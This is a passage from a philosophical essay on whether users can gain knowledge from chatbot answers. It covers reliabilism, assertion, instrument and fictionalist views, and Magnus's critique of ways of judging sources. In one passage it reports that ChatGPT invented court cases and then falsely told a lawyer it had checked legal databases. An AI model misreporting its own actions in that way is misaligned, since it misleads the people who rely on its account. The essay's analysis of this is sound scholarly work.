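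Whether a belief comes from a reliable process depends on how one describes the process, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism. "Listening to this teacher" and "asking this chatbot" are both fairly reliable processes, but neither description distinguishes the founding date from the mason's birthday. Reynolds suggests describing the process by the routes through which facts can affect the answer, and judging that description by how well it predicts success on new questions. On this approach, a user can come to know the founding date, 1703, from the model, as the pupils do from the teacher, but not the mason's birthday.

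### Speaker, instrument, toy or bluffer

The user sees only the answer, and what she may conclude from it depends partly on whether it is an assertion. If it is, she can treat the chatbot as a speaker. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a base model fails the first requirement, and that a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but still fails the second.

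Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain the second requirement in more detail. People must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of how accurate chatbots are, and raters' judgements shape chatbots in training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a current chatbot has interests that a bad reputation could harm. They compare the chatbot to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings, and nobody would say that pressing the button punishes the thermometer.

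Williams and Bayne draw the milder conclusion that chatbots do something close to asserting, which they call proto-assertion. Their reason is that chatbots partly meet several of the usual conditions for assertion. They think a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day also proto-asserts, though she meets few of those conditions. Critics who think assertion cannot come in degrees would reject the category.

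The chatbot might also speak for someone else, like a child whose father sends her to buy flour. This account fits when an organization adopts the chatbot's output. If an airline promises to honour whatever its chatbot tells passengers, they can hold the airline to account, and Moran's assurance view can apply. In most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, nobody has made such a promise.

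The user might instead treat the answer as an instrument reading. On Ernest Sosa's account, which Iizuka discusses, a belief based on an instrument is justified if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has good grounds for assuming so. Iizuka points out that this is too strict. Someone who sets her clock ten minutes fast can still learn the time from it, provided the clock is stable and she knows to subtract ten. Similarly, Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a fight. Once he knew this, he could correct the translation.

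Ori Freiman doubts that the instrument model suits machines that answer in sentences. He has proposed both "AI-testimony" and a separate category of technology-based beliefs. Iizuka objects that nobody has worked out when technology-based beliefs are justified, and prefers to classify beliefs by how the user treats the machine's answer. On this approach, the standards for testimony apply when the user takes the answer at face value, and the standards for instruments apply when the user treats it as a clue to something else.

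In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's words literally mean nothing and that users engage in make-believe. His main example is Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, the early chatbot he had built. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded. Mallory replies that if she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play. People can still learn from such make-believe. A calculator doesn't understand numbers, but pretending that it answers questions is useful because, unlike a Ouija board, it reliably displays the right results.

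Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot just a more convincing prop than a calculator, when it seems closer to being a real speaker. Ruyant (2026) also treats chatbot output as a prop. According to Reynolds, Ruyant thinks a language model represents what it would be appropriate to write, but allows that its text becomes an ordinary email or news story once a person adopts it.

Hicks and colleagues (2024) argue that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning that it is produced with indifference to the truth. Lying is different because a liar cares what the truth is and wants to hide it. *The Polite Liar* makes a related criticism without attributing intentions to the model, and blames training incentives for output that resembles deception. Reynolds thinks attitude is the wrong thing to look for, because a system that cared more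 about the truth would do no better if the facts couldn't influence its answers.

The views imply different advice about bad sources. Russia used the Julian calendar until 1918, so some sources date the founding of Saint Petersburg to 16 May 1703 and others to 27 May. A user might want the modern date of another event from 1703.

| View of the chatbot's answer | All its sources used the old calendar | Its sources mixed the two calendars |
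|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The answer is 11 days out, and the user has no speaker to hold to account | A responsible speaker would mention the disagreement |
| Instrument reading | The user can add 11 days if she knows about the error | She cannot tell whether to add them |
| A new kind of belief | No verdict without a theory of when such beliefs are justified | No verdict |
| Make-believe | The answer is fine in the game but wrong outside it | Either date is fine in the game, and the user has no reason to rely on one |
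| Indifference to truth | The answer deserved no trust anyway | The answer deserved no trust anyway |

Only the instrument view allows that a consistent mistake may do no harm, since users can correct for it. It doesn't help with sources that are wrong at random, because their errors have no pattern to correct. The view that chatbots are indifferent to truth applies equally to the founding date and the mason's birthday, so it doesn't help a user decide which to check.

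### Five ways of judging a source

Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that the usual ways of judging an unfamiliar source work badly on chatbots. One is to ask whether the source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one because it models how people write and has no independent connection to the things they write about. He cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for relying on court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing.

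Style is no better as a guide to what a chatbot knows, because chatbots learn to write like physicists whether or not they get the physics right. An expert style is a sign of knowledge in people, who usually pick up some physics while learning to write that way.

Readers can sometimes spot a wrong answer because its content is implausible. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, it attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can tell from the name alone that this is wrong. But a plausible answer may still be a guess, and a chatbot can state a guess as firmly as a fact.

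A fourth method is to test the source on something the user already knows. A person who passes probably knows more than that, since it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ended exactly where the user's did. But ChatGPT could describe a well-known argument related to a thesis quite well and then get the thesis itself wrong.

The last method is to consult several sources. Asking the same chatbot again adds little, and Magnus wonders why someone who will check traditional sources would need the chatbot at all.

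Iizuka's work suggests a reply. Suppose a chatbot's statements are true with probability *a*, and a user correctly sorts true statements from false ones with probability *b*. If she believes only those she judges to be true, the share of her beliefs that are true is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, about 93% of her beliefs are true, even though the source is poor. If *b* is only 0.6, the share falls to 69%, and at 0.5 her sorting makes no difference. Magnus's points about style and plausibility are reasons to expect a low *b*. Iizuka accepts that nobody yet knows how well people filter machine output.

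Users may be able to raise *b* by considering what kind of statement they have been given. A person who has checked a chatbot's founding dates for 50 large cities has good grounds for trusting the next one, but almost none for trusting what it says about a mason's birthday. Magnus's own test similarly moved from a much-discussed argument to a thesis that only a handful of papers mention by name. He also warns that answers depend on the wording of the question and that developers keep changing their systems, so she would need to repeat her checks after an update.

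Asking again is also more useful than Magnus allows, since DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays were a clear sign that it was guessing.

Magnus's example of the thesis comes from ChatGPT 3.5, which answered from its weights. If a chatbot instead searches, finds the archivist's article and links to it, the user can ask whether the archivist is an authority, a question she already knows how to approach. Search also gives her a reason to consult the chatbot first, since it may find an article she would have missed.
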